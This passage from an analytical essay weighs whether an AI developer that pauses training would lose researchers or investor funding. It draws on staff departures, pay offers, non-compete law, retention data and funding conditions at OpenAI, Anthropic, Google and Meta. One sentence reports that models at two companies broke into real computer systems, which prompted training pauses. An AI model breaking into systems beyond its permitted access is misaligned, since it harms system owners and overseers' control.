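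There is still a good case for treating the crisis as a warning. The board had full legal control and was better protected from investors than almost any other in the industry, yet it gave way within five days, before more than a handful of people had resigned. A long pause would threaten some of the same things as Altman's dismissal did, especially the value of employees' shares. The people who left would also have taken almost all their ability to build AI to their next employer. Nadella testified that he had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or going to Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News. Murati feared losing researchers to the same two rivals. By Monday, OpenAI customers were also contacting Anthropic and Cohere because they wanted an alternative in case the trouble continued.

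The failed attempt to remove Altman may also have left OpenAI less able to slow down later. A board that fails to impose a decision on its staff can lose the members most willing to try again. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, and Fortune (2023) described Taylor and Summers, who joined, as "more investor-friendly". Nadella said he had mostly proposed general business leaders as directors because he "didn't think the challenge was safety".

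However, signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs. The signatures were public, and once 747 people had signed, only 23 had not. Anyone who expected Altman to return had an obvious reason not to be among those 23. Staff had pressed Sutskever over the weekend to change sides, and more junior employees probably felt no freer than he did. Signing also became safer with every new name, because the board could not punish everyone. Resigning would have meant giving up a familiar team and a possible payout, even with a job waiting. The few who had resigned by Friday night did so before Microsoft had made any offer, so their resignations are better evidence of conviction than the signatures, but they left over Altman and Brockman.

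The staff also wanted to keep OpenAI together. They demanded the return of a leader they trusted, and a pause that such a leader ordered and explained would start with that trust. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the board's action lowered both the expected value of the shares and people's attachment to the company, while a pause would not necessarily lower both. A pause could also lead to the same threat only if a rival were willing to hire everyone, and Microsoft had unusually strong means and reasons to do so. It already had the compute and the rights to OpenAI's technology, and it stood to lose a partnership in which it had invested billions if the staff scattered.

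The second reading fits the details better. The crisis is strong evidence that a board cannot force an unexplained decision on researchers who have somewhere else to go and a large payment at risk. But it is only weak evidence of how many would resign over a pause, because OpenAI's staff got what they wanted before they had to decide whether to leave. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 are a more direct test of that question.

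## What makes capabilities researchers leave or stay

Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, but very few did. Actual job changes are better evidence of what researchers want. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that top researchers weigh their potential earnings, access to compute, each company's chances of leading the field, and whether its leaders will use that power responsibly. A pause would affect some of these much more than others.

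### What a pause changes

Salary is the part of a researcher's pay that a slowdown threatens least, because a developer with money in the bank can keep paying it. Top researchers also earn most of their money from shares and bonuses. The best-paid research engineers at Meta had base salaries of up to $440,000 in 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and shares and bonuses could double or triple the total.

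Unvested shares are more at risk. A commenter on *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* expects the value of a stake in future profits to fall drastically if a company stops capabilities work, though a short pause should reduce it much less.

A pause can also delay a tender offer or a stock market listing, or lower the share price. The effect on staff is unclear, because people waiting to sell their shares have a reason to stay until they can, but a long wait makes a job at a company closer to listing more attractive.

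If a company slows down by cancelling only its largest training run, it frees compute, and its capabilities researchers may get more of it for small experiments. If it stops all capabilities experiments, they lose the work they came to do, which a rival can offer them.

Announcing a slowdown does not immediately change who a researcher works with, so colleagues become a reason to leave only if enough of them quit or seem likely to.

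Many researchers also want the public to use what they have built. Holding back a finished model is probably harder for them to accept than pausing training and delaying the next one, because they have already done the work.

A slowdown could strengthen or weaken capabilities researchers' belief in the company, because some would see a pause as a reason for pride and others as a betrayal. An OpenAI investor quoted in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) thought that AI chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. Whether safety-minded researchers actually move towards cautious companies is a separate question.

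### Noam Shazeer's departures from Google

Noam Shazeer is the clearest case of a researcher leaving over an employer's caution. He co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By 2021 he had helped build a chatbot at Google that the company would not release. Futurism, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Google cited safety concerns. Shazeer left that year and founded a chatbot start-up, Character.AI, with his colleague Daniel de Freitas.

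Google got Shazeer back in 2024 by paying Character.AI about $2.7 billion, officially for a licence to the start-up's technology. Slashdot's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion To Bring Back an AI Genius* (2024) quotes a report that people inside Google widely saw his return as the main reason for the payment, and that Character.AI had begun to struggle. Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from his stake in the start-up. According to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*, Google co-founder Sergey Brin helped arrange the return and said the company had been too timid about releasing AI.

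Shazeer, one of Google's best researchers, left the company for a second time in June 2026, to join OpenAI. Google's caution about releasing a chatbot may explain his first departure, after which it spent billions to win him back, but it cannot explain the second. By then Google had long been releasing chatbots, and he was co-leading Gemini, its main family of models.

Shazeer has not publicly explained the move. He may dislike slow organisations, whatever makes them slow. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, before leaving in 2021, he is thought to have written an anonymous memo calling Google too bureaucratic, slow and risk-averse to beat smaller rivals. Current and former staff told Kahn much the same about Google in 2026. If this is why he left both times, caution is only one of several things that can make such a person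 leave.

Money may be another reason. *谷歌为何突然流失多位AI人才？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) relays a Business Insider article arguing that Google's shares had limited room to grow because the company was already worth more than $4 trillion, while OpenAI was preparing to list. When Shazeer left in 2021, he also gained a founder's stake in a new company. Kahn doubts that money explains Shazeer's latest move, since he was already extremely rich.

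Shazeer's departure from Google in 2021 is good evidence that a company can lose a leading researcher by withholding a product, though three moves by one person cannot establish why researchers in general leave or stay. It is weaker evidence about a pause in training, because Google continued its research that year. Shazeer also left for a new company rather than an established rival, and OpenAI hired him only after Google had ended the policy he objected to.

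### Meta's offers in 2025

In 2025 Meta tried to catch up with its competitors by hiring their researchers for a new "superintelligence" lab. Wired reported that it made at least ten very large offers to OpenAI staff, the highest worth up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year (summarised in OODA Loop's *Here's What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent*).

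Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) lists other reported offers from Meta. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, received a deal worth $250 million over four years. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, the start-up Mira Murati launched after leaving OpenAI, turned down an offer that might have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that report "inaccurate and ridiculous". Sam Altman said that Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers said to have received one, called that "fake news". The offers were clearly enormous, but the highest figures are uncertain, and much of the pay was in Meta shares, which could fall in value.

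A paused company could not assume that staff who turned down a rival's offer would still be there months later. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman boasted that nobody of significance had accepted Meta's offers, and that several people then left within days. BGR's *Thinking Machines Lab AI Engineers Refused Meta's $1 Billion Hiring Offers* reported Murati's statement that nobody at Thinking Machines had taken Meta's money. Tulloch left for Meta a few months later.

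Meta also had trouble keeping people. An investor claimed in Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Reportedly Offering Up to Nine-Figure Pay for Researchers* that, before its hiring campaign, Meta was losing researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic despite paying more than $2 million a year. Gizmodo reported that at least eight employees left the new lab within about two months of the campaign. Someone Goldman (2025) interviewed had predicted that huge pay "will not stick if the company feels unstable" or looks bad on a researcher's record.

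Thinking Machines also had trouble keeping staff, although it was reportedly discussing new funding at a $50 billion valuation. By January 2026 it had lost Tulloch and at least five others, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported in August that Lilian Weng had become the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. Weng said the role was damaging her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Neither Meta nor Thinking Machines had slowed down for safety.

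### Google in 2026

Google's staff losses in 2026 show what can happen when a developer falls behind unintentionally. Its Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), DeepMind engineers said the company had failed to prioritize coding ability. In the week that Shazeer left, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced a move to Anthropic. Two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed.

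The staff Nolan interviewed attributed departures to large offers from rivals, frustration at being behind, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet listed. They also described burnout. One engineer had been working 60-hour weeks to help Google catch up. Google offered some staff large retention bonuses, but employees said these did not make up for the exhaustion.

The broadest figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, Meta hired 3 for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22.

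A lower ratio of hires to departures can reflect slower hiring as well as more departures, and a fast-growing company will have a high ratio even if many people leave. DeepMind's research and engineering staff grew by about 27 percent a year, compared with 97 percent at OpenAI and 152 percent at Anthropic, which both started from a much smaller base. Zeki also found that 19.2 percent of the people who left DeepMind in the past year specialised in language models or multimodal systems, against 15.6 percent of those who joined. If two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind would have gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost, although Nolan calls this a net loss.

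Zeki's data also gives a rough estimate of how many leavers join rivals. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, a total of 60 percent. These percentages may mislead, though, because a few people matter far more than the rest, and some of the best-known did not join a rival. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August with several top researchers to found a start-up. Google's parent company, Alphabet, helped to fund it, according to The Week's *Google* (2026).

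A pause would recreate only some of these conditions. It should reduce the pressure to work 60-hour weeks, and it might suit researchers who joined DeepMind to do open-ended science and then had to build products. But DeepMind tightened its publication rules in 2025 and introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, and Zeki's researchers think this made the company less attractive to work for. Although DeepMind did this to keep its methods from competitors, a pause that restricted publication could have a similar effect, because researchers who cannot publish may not care much about the reason.

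A long pause would resemble Google's troubles mainly in the loss of competitive position. A developer with a lead can stop for a while before its staff are behind, whereas Google's staff were already behind when many of them left. Google could also afford to replace the people it lost. Its experience suggests that a rich company can fall behind, lose famous researchers and still grow, but a company that needed new investment to pay its staff might not.

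Some departures were unrelated to Google's position. Several employees said publicly that they had resigned over its deal to let the Pentagon use its AI, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

### Non-competes, notice and vesting

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a competitor for a set period after leaving. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has treated such clauses as void since the nineteenth century, with narrow exceptions. Most American employees can also resign without notice, so a researcher could move from one company to the other within days. Trade secret law protects the old employer's code and documents, but it is much less effective at stopping former employees from using what they remember, such as which experiments failed.

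Michigan began to enforce non-compete clauses in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that inventors' job mobility then fell by about 8 percent relative to other states that did not enforce them. The effect was stronger for inventors in narrow technical fields, and many AI researchers probably work in such fields. Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) found that mobility then rose by 11 percent and the pay of new hires by 4 percent.

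These effects are modest. If 10 percent of a developer's researchers would leave in a normal year, a change of the size seen in Michigan would reduce that to about 9.2 percent. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) found a larger difference, with college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changing employers about 40 percent more often than the average for the cities studied. But Silicon Valley also has unusually many similar employers close together, so the law may explain only part of the gap. None of these studies examined a sudden rush to leave one company.

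British law is stricter on employees. Courts there will enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect its business, and skilled staff often have to give one to three months' notice. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind held some of its British staff to non-competes of six months, or a year for some senior researchers, and paid them during that time.

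Non-compete clauses matter most during a short pause. Suppose a researcher resigns on the first day of a three-month pause and has to wait six months before joining a rival. By the time the new job starts, the old employer has been training models again for three months, so leaving to escape the pause would make little sense. If the pause lasted a year, the researcher could start the new job six months before the old employer resumed training. Non-competes also often only delay a determined person. Jumper and the two colleagues who followed him to Anthropic were all based in London.

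Vesting gives staff at any developer a reason to delay leaving, but competition has weakened this incentive. According to Kahn, Google gave some top DeepMind researchers special share options that vest on an accelerated schedule, to stop Meta and others from hiring them. Meta's largest offers included shares that vested immediately in the first year. Curi lists favourable vesting among the benefits elite researchers now receive. Fast vesting makes a job more attractive at the start, but soon leaves the employee with less to lose by resigning. A rival can also compensate recruits for whatever they give up by leaving, as Microsoft was prepared to do for OpenAI's staff in 2023.

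In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or risk losing shares that had already vested. Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company dropped the terms and released most former staff from the promise. The agreement did not restrict where people worked next, but the threat to their shares could have made leaving feel riskier. The backlash suggests that a company that tried to keep staff this way during a pause would lose much of the trust it needed.

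### Leverage and knowledge

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that capabilities staff are the most dangerous people for a paused company to lose. They tend to be senior in status and long-serving, so they can rally the rest of the workforce. They could also take inside information and rare skills to a rival.

Researchers do seem to have leverage, but they do not always use it to push for faster development. Curi describes a small group of elite researchers who have repeatedly challenged company strategy in 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers openly criticised it. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. However, a researcher loses less from a law that binds every developer than from a pause at their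 own company, so those who support such a law may not support a pause.

The claim about knowledge is harder to assess now that AI writes much of the code at leading developers. Programming skill has become less scarce, so a rival gains less by hiring someone for it. According to Axios' account of the June departures, the most sought-after researchers instead offer judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other scientists. AI tools may make that judgement more valuable, because one person can now direct much more work.

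Investors seem to agree that such people matter. Kahn reports that Alphabet's shares fell by more than 5 percent on the Monday after Shazeer and Jumper announced their departures. With the company valued at $4 trillion, that is a loss of about $200 billion. However, share prices move for many reasons, and the fall reflects what investors feared rather than how much the two men would help their new employers.

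Shazeer's time at Google is a more direct test of how much one person can do. The Standard's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* credits him as a key figure in Gemini's progress towards matching ChatGPT, but Gemini fell behind again while he was still co-leading it. An outstanding researcher may help a company a great deal, but cannot make up for wrong priorities or slow management.

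Automation also gives researchers a new reason to stay. Someone who leaves a frontier developer loses access to its unreleased models, which may be better than anything the new employer has. Anthropic's staff, for example, could use Mythos while the company withheld it from the public. A company that pauses keeps this advantage only until a rival has better internal models.

A commenter on the *Employee Incentives* post points out that AI able to improve itself would let developers replace talent with compute. Departures would then do less harm to a paused company, since it could resume work with fewer people, and rivals would gain less from hiring the researchers who left. Keeping researchers off the market would also do little to slow those rivals.

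## Whether safety-minded researchers move towards cautious companies

A developer that slows down may lose some of the people who want to build more capable models, but it may also attract people who think AI is already improving too fast. If it gains enough of them, the first premise of the argument against slowing down is false, at least for staff.

### Recruiting on a reputation for responsibility

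Dario Amodei has made this claim in the most detail. In his November 2026 essay, he writes that when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that "almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have told them so.

Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which competition for staff pushes the whole industry towards safer practices. He adds that it works best when the company setting the example is also in the lead. But a developer considering a long pause might have to give up its lead to set the example.

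If Amodei is right, the careful company gains staff and its rivals become more careful. But the gain in staff may not last, because once rivals have adopted Anthropic's safety practices, those practices are no longer a reason to choose Anthropic.

Amodei's evidence is thin. He does not say what the practices were or how many candidates named them. A new recruit talking to the chief executive has good reason to mention the company's principles rather than its shares, and the rivals heard a message that Amodei had asked recruits to pass on. A rival can also publish a safety policy without losing much, but halting a training run to win over a few candidates would sacrifice far more. Amodei does not claim that better recruiting would make up for a halt, and in the same essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

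An anonymous OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives must prioritise safety to keep top researchers. The investor had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, but this was one person's opinion, without figures. Curi also reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and interprets this as a sign that the company will tolerate only limited dissent. Its executives evidently did not think they had to keep every researcher happy.

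### Departures from OpenAI

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over its direction. They formed Anthropic in 2021, as Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) recounts, and it has since presented itself as the more safety-minded of the two companies. Several of the founders, including Amodei, had helped build GPT-3, OpenAI's most advanced language model at the time, so OpenAI lost capabilities staff as well as safety staff.

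The founders created a new rival instead of joining an existing one, and by 2026 it was ahead of OpenAI. Whether that lowered the overall risk is debatable, because the new company takes the dangers seriously but also puts pressure on OpenAI to keep up.

A second group left in 2024. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, resigned after "disagreeing with OpenAI leadership about the company's core priorities" for some time (quoted in The American Bazaar). OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike now leads safety research at Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence.

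Leike's move fits the pattern Amodei describes, in which a safety researcher loses faith in one developer and joins another that seems more careful. It is good evidence that such researchers exist, but measuring how common they are requires data on many more employees.

### What the data on job moves show

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles. In its report on technology workers, SignalFire (2025) calculated how many employees at each company were still there after two years. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, these employees were hired between 2021 and early 2023. In August 2025, SignalFire published separate figures, reported by OODA Loop, on how many engineers each company hired for every one it lost. The last column below comes from Zeki Data, the British firm that also tracked departures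 from DeepMind.

| Company | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | Engineers hired for each one lost (OODA Loop) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Nolan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 97% |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 2.07 | no figure |

Anthropic comes first in every column. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to make the opposite move. The ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favour.

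The retention figures cover all employees, including sales and office staff, and depend on accurate LinkedIn profiles. Anthropic was also very small at the start of the period. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) notes that small headcounts and short histories make retention at Anthropic and OpenAI difficult to assess. If SignalFire's Anthropic group contained 200 people, the standard error on its 80 percent retention rate would be about three percentage points, so Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind could easily be due to chance.

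The 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to dismiss. But many of the OpenAI employees in the calculation were there during the board crisis of November 2023 and the departures of 2024, and some may have left because of the turmoil rather than because they wanted a more careful employer.

A retention rate of 80 percent is not exceptional among large technology companies either. SignalFire (2026) estimated that about 9 percent of engineers at twelve of them leave each year, so about 83 percent would remain after two years. The comparison is rough, since new employees tend to leave more often than established ones. *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (SignalFire, 2025) also named Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as the companies that best keep their engineers. Most of them do not train frontier models, so their engineers must be staying for reasons other than caution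 about AI.

Zeki's more recent figures, from August 2026, cover only researchers and engineers, not managers, executives or interns. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, the largest share, 25 percent, went to Anthropic, but 21 percent went to Meta.

Meta came close to Anthropic despite having no comparable reputation for caution, which suggests that researchers were not mainly looking for a cautious employer. Meta was offering some of them enormous sums. The pattern is similar in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where Nolan reports that DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Anthropic and Mistral gained the most, and Mistral, a French developer, is not known for unusual caution either. The DeepMind staff whom Nolan interviewed did not list safety among the reasons for the departures.

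### Growth, shares and other explanations

Anthropic was growing faster than its rivals throughout this period, and growth alone can cause more staff to move to a company from its rivals than the other way. Suppose an older company has 1,000 engineers and is growing by 10 percent a year, while a younger one has 250 and is growing by 150 percent. If 10 percent of the engineers at each leave every year, the older company has to hire 200 engineers in a year to grow and replace those who leave, and the younger one has to hire 400.

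Suppose that engineers have no preference between the two companies and go where the vacancies are. If 10 percent of the younger company's leavers join the older one, then 20 percent of the older company's leavers will join the younger one, because the younger company has twice as many vacancies. So 20 engineers move from the older company to the younger for every 2.5 who move the other way, a ratio of eight to one.

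SignalFire does not say whether it adjusted its ratios for company size. If it did, the same calculation would give only two to one, and most of Anthropic's advantage would need another explanation. SignalFire thought some imbalance was to be expected because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team for others to recruit from.

Another explanation is the appeal of shares in a company that is about to go public, which The Next Web (2026) counted among the reasons for leaving Google. Staff who already hold such shares also have a reason to stay, so the shares could raise both hiring and retention at Anthropic even if none of the staff cared about safety.

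Cash is a less likely explanation, because Amodei was unwilling to match the salaries Meta offered in 2025, according to TechRepublic. Some of Anthropic's staff presumably turned down more money, which suggests they valued something else about the company, but that could have been their colleagues or the prospect of a much higher share price. When SignalFire tried to explain Anthropic's success, it listed researchers' autonomy, flexible working, a culture that welcomes unconventional thinkers, and the popularity of Claude models among programmers, but it did not mention safety.

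Some safety researchers also move in the other direction. VKTR reported that Dylan Scandinaro, an AI safety researcher, left Anthropic for OpenAI. A safety researcher may reasonably prefer the less careful company if it has more to fix or offers a more senior job.

A researcher could isolate the effect of caution only by seeing one company become more or less careful while its growth and share price continued roughly as before. A possible test came early in 2026, when Anthropic removed what the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* called a core safety commitment. Suppose that 8 percent of Anthropic's safety researchers left in the year before the change and 12 percent in the year after, while the figure at OpenAI rose from 12 to 13 percent. Subtracting OpenAI's one-point rise from Anthropic's four-point rise would suggest that the change drove away about 3 percent of Anthropic's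 safety researchers.

Nobody seems to have published such figures, and they would be hard to interpret because Anthropic was in a public conflict with the US Department of War in the same period. That conflict may have made it more attractive to some of the people put off by the weaker commitment. Zeki's data show that Anthropic was still the leading destination for people leaving DeepMind in the year to August 2026, but part of that year came before the change.

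Job offers would provide a cleaner comparison. Some candidates hold offers from two developers at similar pay, and their choices would show how much a safety policy or a pause mattered to them. The comparison would need to separate capabilities staff from safety staff, because a pause that attracted only safety staff could leave the company short of people when training resumed. According to SignalFire, 95 percent of candidates accept Anthropic's offers, but that figure does not show how many had another offer or what it was worth.

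### People who left Anthropic over safety

If caution attracts researchers, a company with a careful reputation should lose some of them when it fails to live up to that reputation. Anthropic has lost several people this way.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His work was closer to that of capabilities staff than to that of safety staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes his view that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as responsible.

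Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. Because leaving cost him money, his resignation is better evidence of conviction than a signature on a letter.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually force it to "skip steps in the oversight process". He left even though both Anthropic and OpenAI had by then paused some training while they investigated incidents in which their models had broken into real computer systems.

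Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton writes that competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety and that "this is not about one particular company". He thinks even holding progress at its present pace could be a success, but doubts that governments will agree to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening inside them. He joined METR partly to change that.

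Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He told colleagues that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", though he also wrote in his letter that the world was in peril from much more than AI. He wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he was entering "a period of quiet".

None of these departures is known to have helped a rival frontier developer. METR does not train frontier models, and the reports by Mills and Nolan on Coxon's resignation mention no new employer. Benton may continue to make Anthropic's models safer, since outside evaluators can find problems that a developer has missed. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving some evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. The transfer share, as the argument against slowing down uses the term, is zero for people like Benton and Sharma.

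Their departures can still do harm at the company they leave. If the most worried people leave, those who remain will be less worried on average, and fewer of them will push for a pause when one is needed. OpenAI may have had this problem after both leaders of its Superalignment team left in 2024.

But most worried employees seem to stay. After Coxon's post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Neither resigned. Benton explains that if such people stop, less conscientious people may take their places, but if they carry on, they may take part in something terrible.

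Someone who stays at Anthropic for this reason would probably welcome a pause, as long as it did not hand the lead to a less careful company. A pause might also have kept some of the people who left, but this is less certain because Benton and Coxon were both objecting to a race among several companies, which one company cannot end by stopping.

Anthropic was hiring so many more people than it lost that a few resignations over safety would barely change its headcount. They matter more as a sign of what other employees believe, especially since two senior colleagues supported Coxon in public.

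### The July 2026 statement

*Pacing the Frontier* shows that these worries extend well beyond Anthropic. Its online version has 1,171 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies, and Nolan later put the total at more than 1,300. Zeki was tracking 20,900 researchers and engineers in August. If that group had included all 1,171 signatories, about one in eighteen of its members would have signed. The two groups do not match exactly, and many people who agreed with the statement may have had reasons not to sign.

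The names at the top include several of the people in charge of making models more capable:

- Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer
- Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief executive and chief science officer
- Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist
- John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines
- Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer

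The signatories warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked only that the US government support international work on the technical and political tools that would be "needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

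This commitment is much weaker than support for a pause. The signatories did not say that development should slow down now, and they did not ask any company to stop alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that going slower would give the world much-needed time but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Schulman went a little further, hoping that companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

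Researchers who would accept an industry-wide slowdown may still object if only their own company slows down. The statement is therefore weak evidence of how many of its signatories would stay if their company paused alone.

The list of signatories undermines the idea that capabilities researchers as a group want to go as fast as possible. If a company paused, some of its senior capabilities staff would probably understand why, as would some at its rivals, whom it could in principle recruit. But the signatories work at Meta, Google and OpenAI as well as Anthropic, so concern about the pace of AI has not by itself led them all to join the company with the most cautious reputation.

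Pachocki's history also shows that researchers' views on safety don't reliably predict whether they will stay. He was one of the few people who resigned from OpenAI over Altman's dismissal in November 2023, and less than three years later he signed a statement asking for the means to slow AI down. A developer planning a pause would need to know whether researchers like him trusted the people who ordered it, as well as whether they agreed with the reasons.

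## What investors can do to a company that slows down

Shareholders who object to a pause cannot take back money they have already invested, but they can refuse to provide more, withhold money they promised on conditions, vote to replace the directors, or sue. They can also sell their shares, which can push down the share price and make employees' shares worth less.

### Refusing new money

A developer that spends $3 billion and earns $1 billion a month, with $12 billion in the bank, will run out of money in six months. If a funding round takes three months to arrange, the developer has to begin talks within three months, and a pause at that point would give investors a reason to cut their forecasts. The lead investor, who usually negotiates the price that the others pay, could offer less per share, invest less, ask for new conditions or withdraw. With $72 billion in the bank, the same developer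 could pause for a year and resume long before it needed to raise money.

In 2025, OpenAI spent about $21 billion more than it took in, or roughly $2.4 billion every six weeks. An analyst quoted in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) thought the company had few sources besides the stock market for the capital it needed.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and a private share sale alongside it. With the $131 billion it already held, that makes about $248 billion. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company has also signed up for $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases.

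Besides refusing to renew a loan, lenders can sometimes demand early repayment if the borrower breaks certain terms, such as a requirement to keep a minimum amount of cash. A pause would not usually break such a term directly, but a long fall in revenue might. Some of Anthropic's potential lenders are also its suppliers. Zinner reports that Broadcom, which sells Anthropic computing equipment, has offered to finance part of the cost and has bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. Broadcom would lose sales if a long pause reduced Anthropic's need for equipment, but it has good reason to keep a large customer solvent.

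Money that investors refuse to put into a paused company can go directly to a rival that is raising funds at the same time. Selling shares has a weaker effect. If a shareholder sells Anthropic stock and buys Alphabet stock on the open market, the cash goes to whoever sold the Alphabet shares, not to Alphabet. Alphabet gains only if the higher share price later helps it raise money or attract staff. The transfer share for investors' money is therefore probably highest when the paused company and its rivals are all looking for new funding.

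### Conditions on promised money

OpenAI has twice accepted large sums that came with a deadline. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion by selling notes that would later convert into shares. According to press reports at the time, the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure as a for-profit company within two years. Investors generally cannot withdraw their money from a company, but these notes were a form of debt until they converted.

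SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed in spring 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. It announced two payments, $10 billion in April and $30 billion in December, with other investors funding part of each. The second payment would fall from $30 billion to $10 billion if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by the end of the year.

OpenAI met both deadlines. It had planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped that part of the restructuring in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It completed the restructuring in October with the nonprofit still in control, and SoftBank paid the rest of its share in December.

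These deals show that investors can make delay very expensive for a company, but both deals concerned delay to a legal reorganisation. A training pause in the autumn of 2025 would not have triggered either condition as long as the reorganisation was completed on time. SoftBank also went ahead even though the nonprofit kept more power than OpenAI had first proposed.

Other conditions could penalise a pause more directly. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a non-binding letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in instalments, as each gigawatt of new computing capacity came into use. Under that plan, OpenAI would have received less money if it had paused and then built fewer data centres.

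Some of Anthropic's funding is conditional too. Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on request, subject to conditions, and $10 billion of that remained after Google bought shares in November 2026. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction from before the filing was public, parts of Amazon's commitment of up to $33 billion also depend on milestones. A pause would endanger this money only if it made Anthropic fail to meet the conditions. Even then, the remaining $10 billion from Google is only about 4 percent of $248 billion.

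### Voting to end a pause

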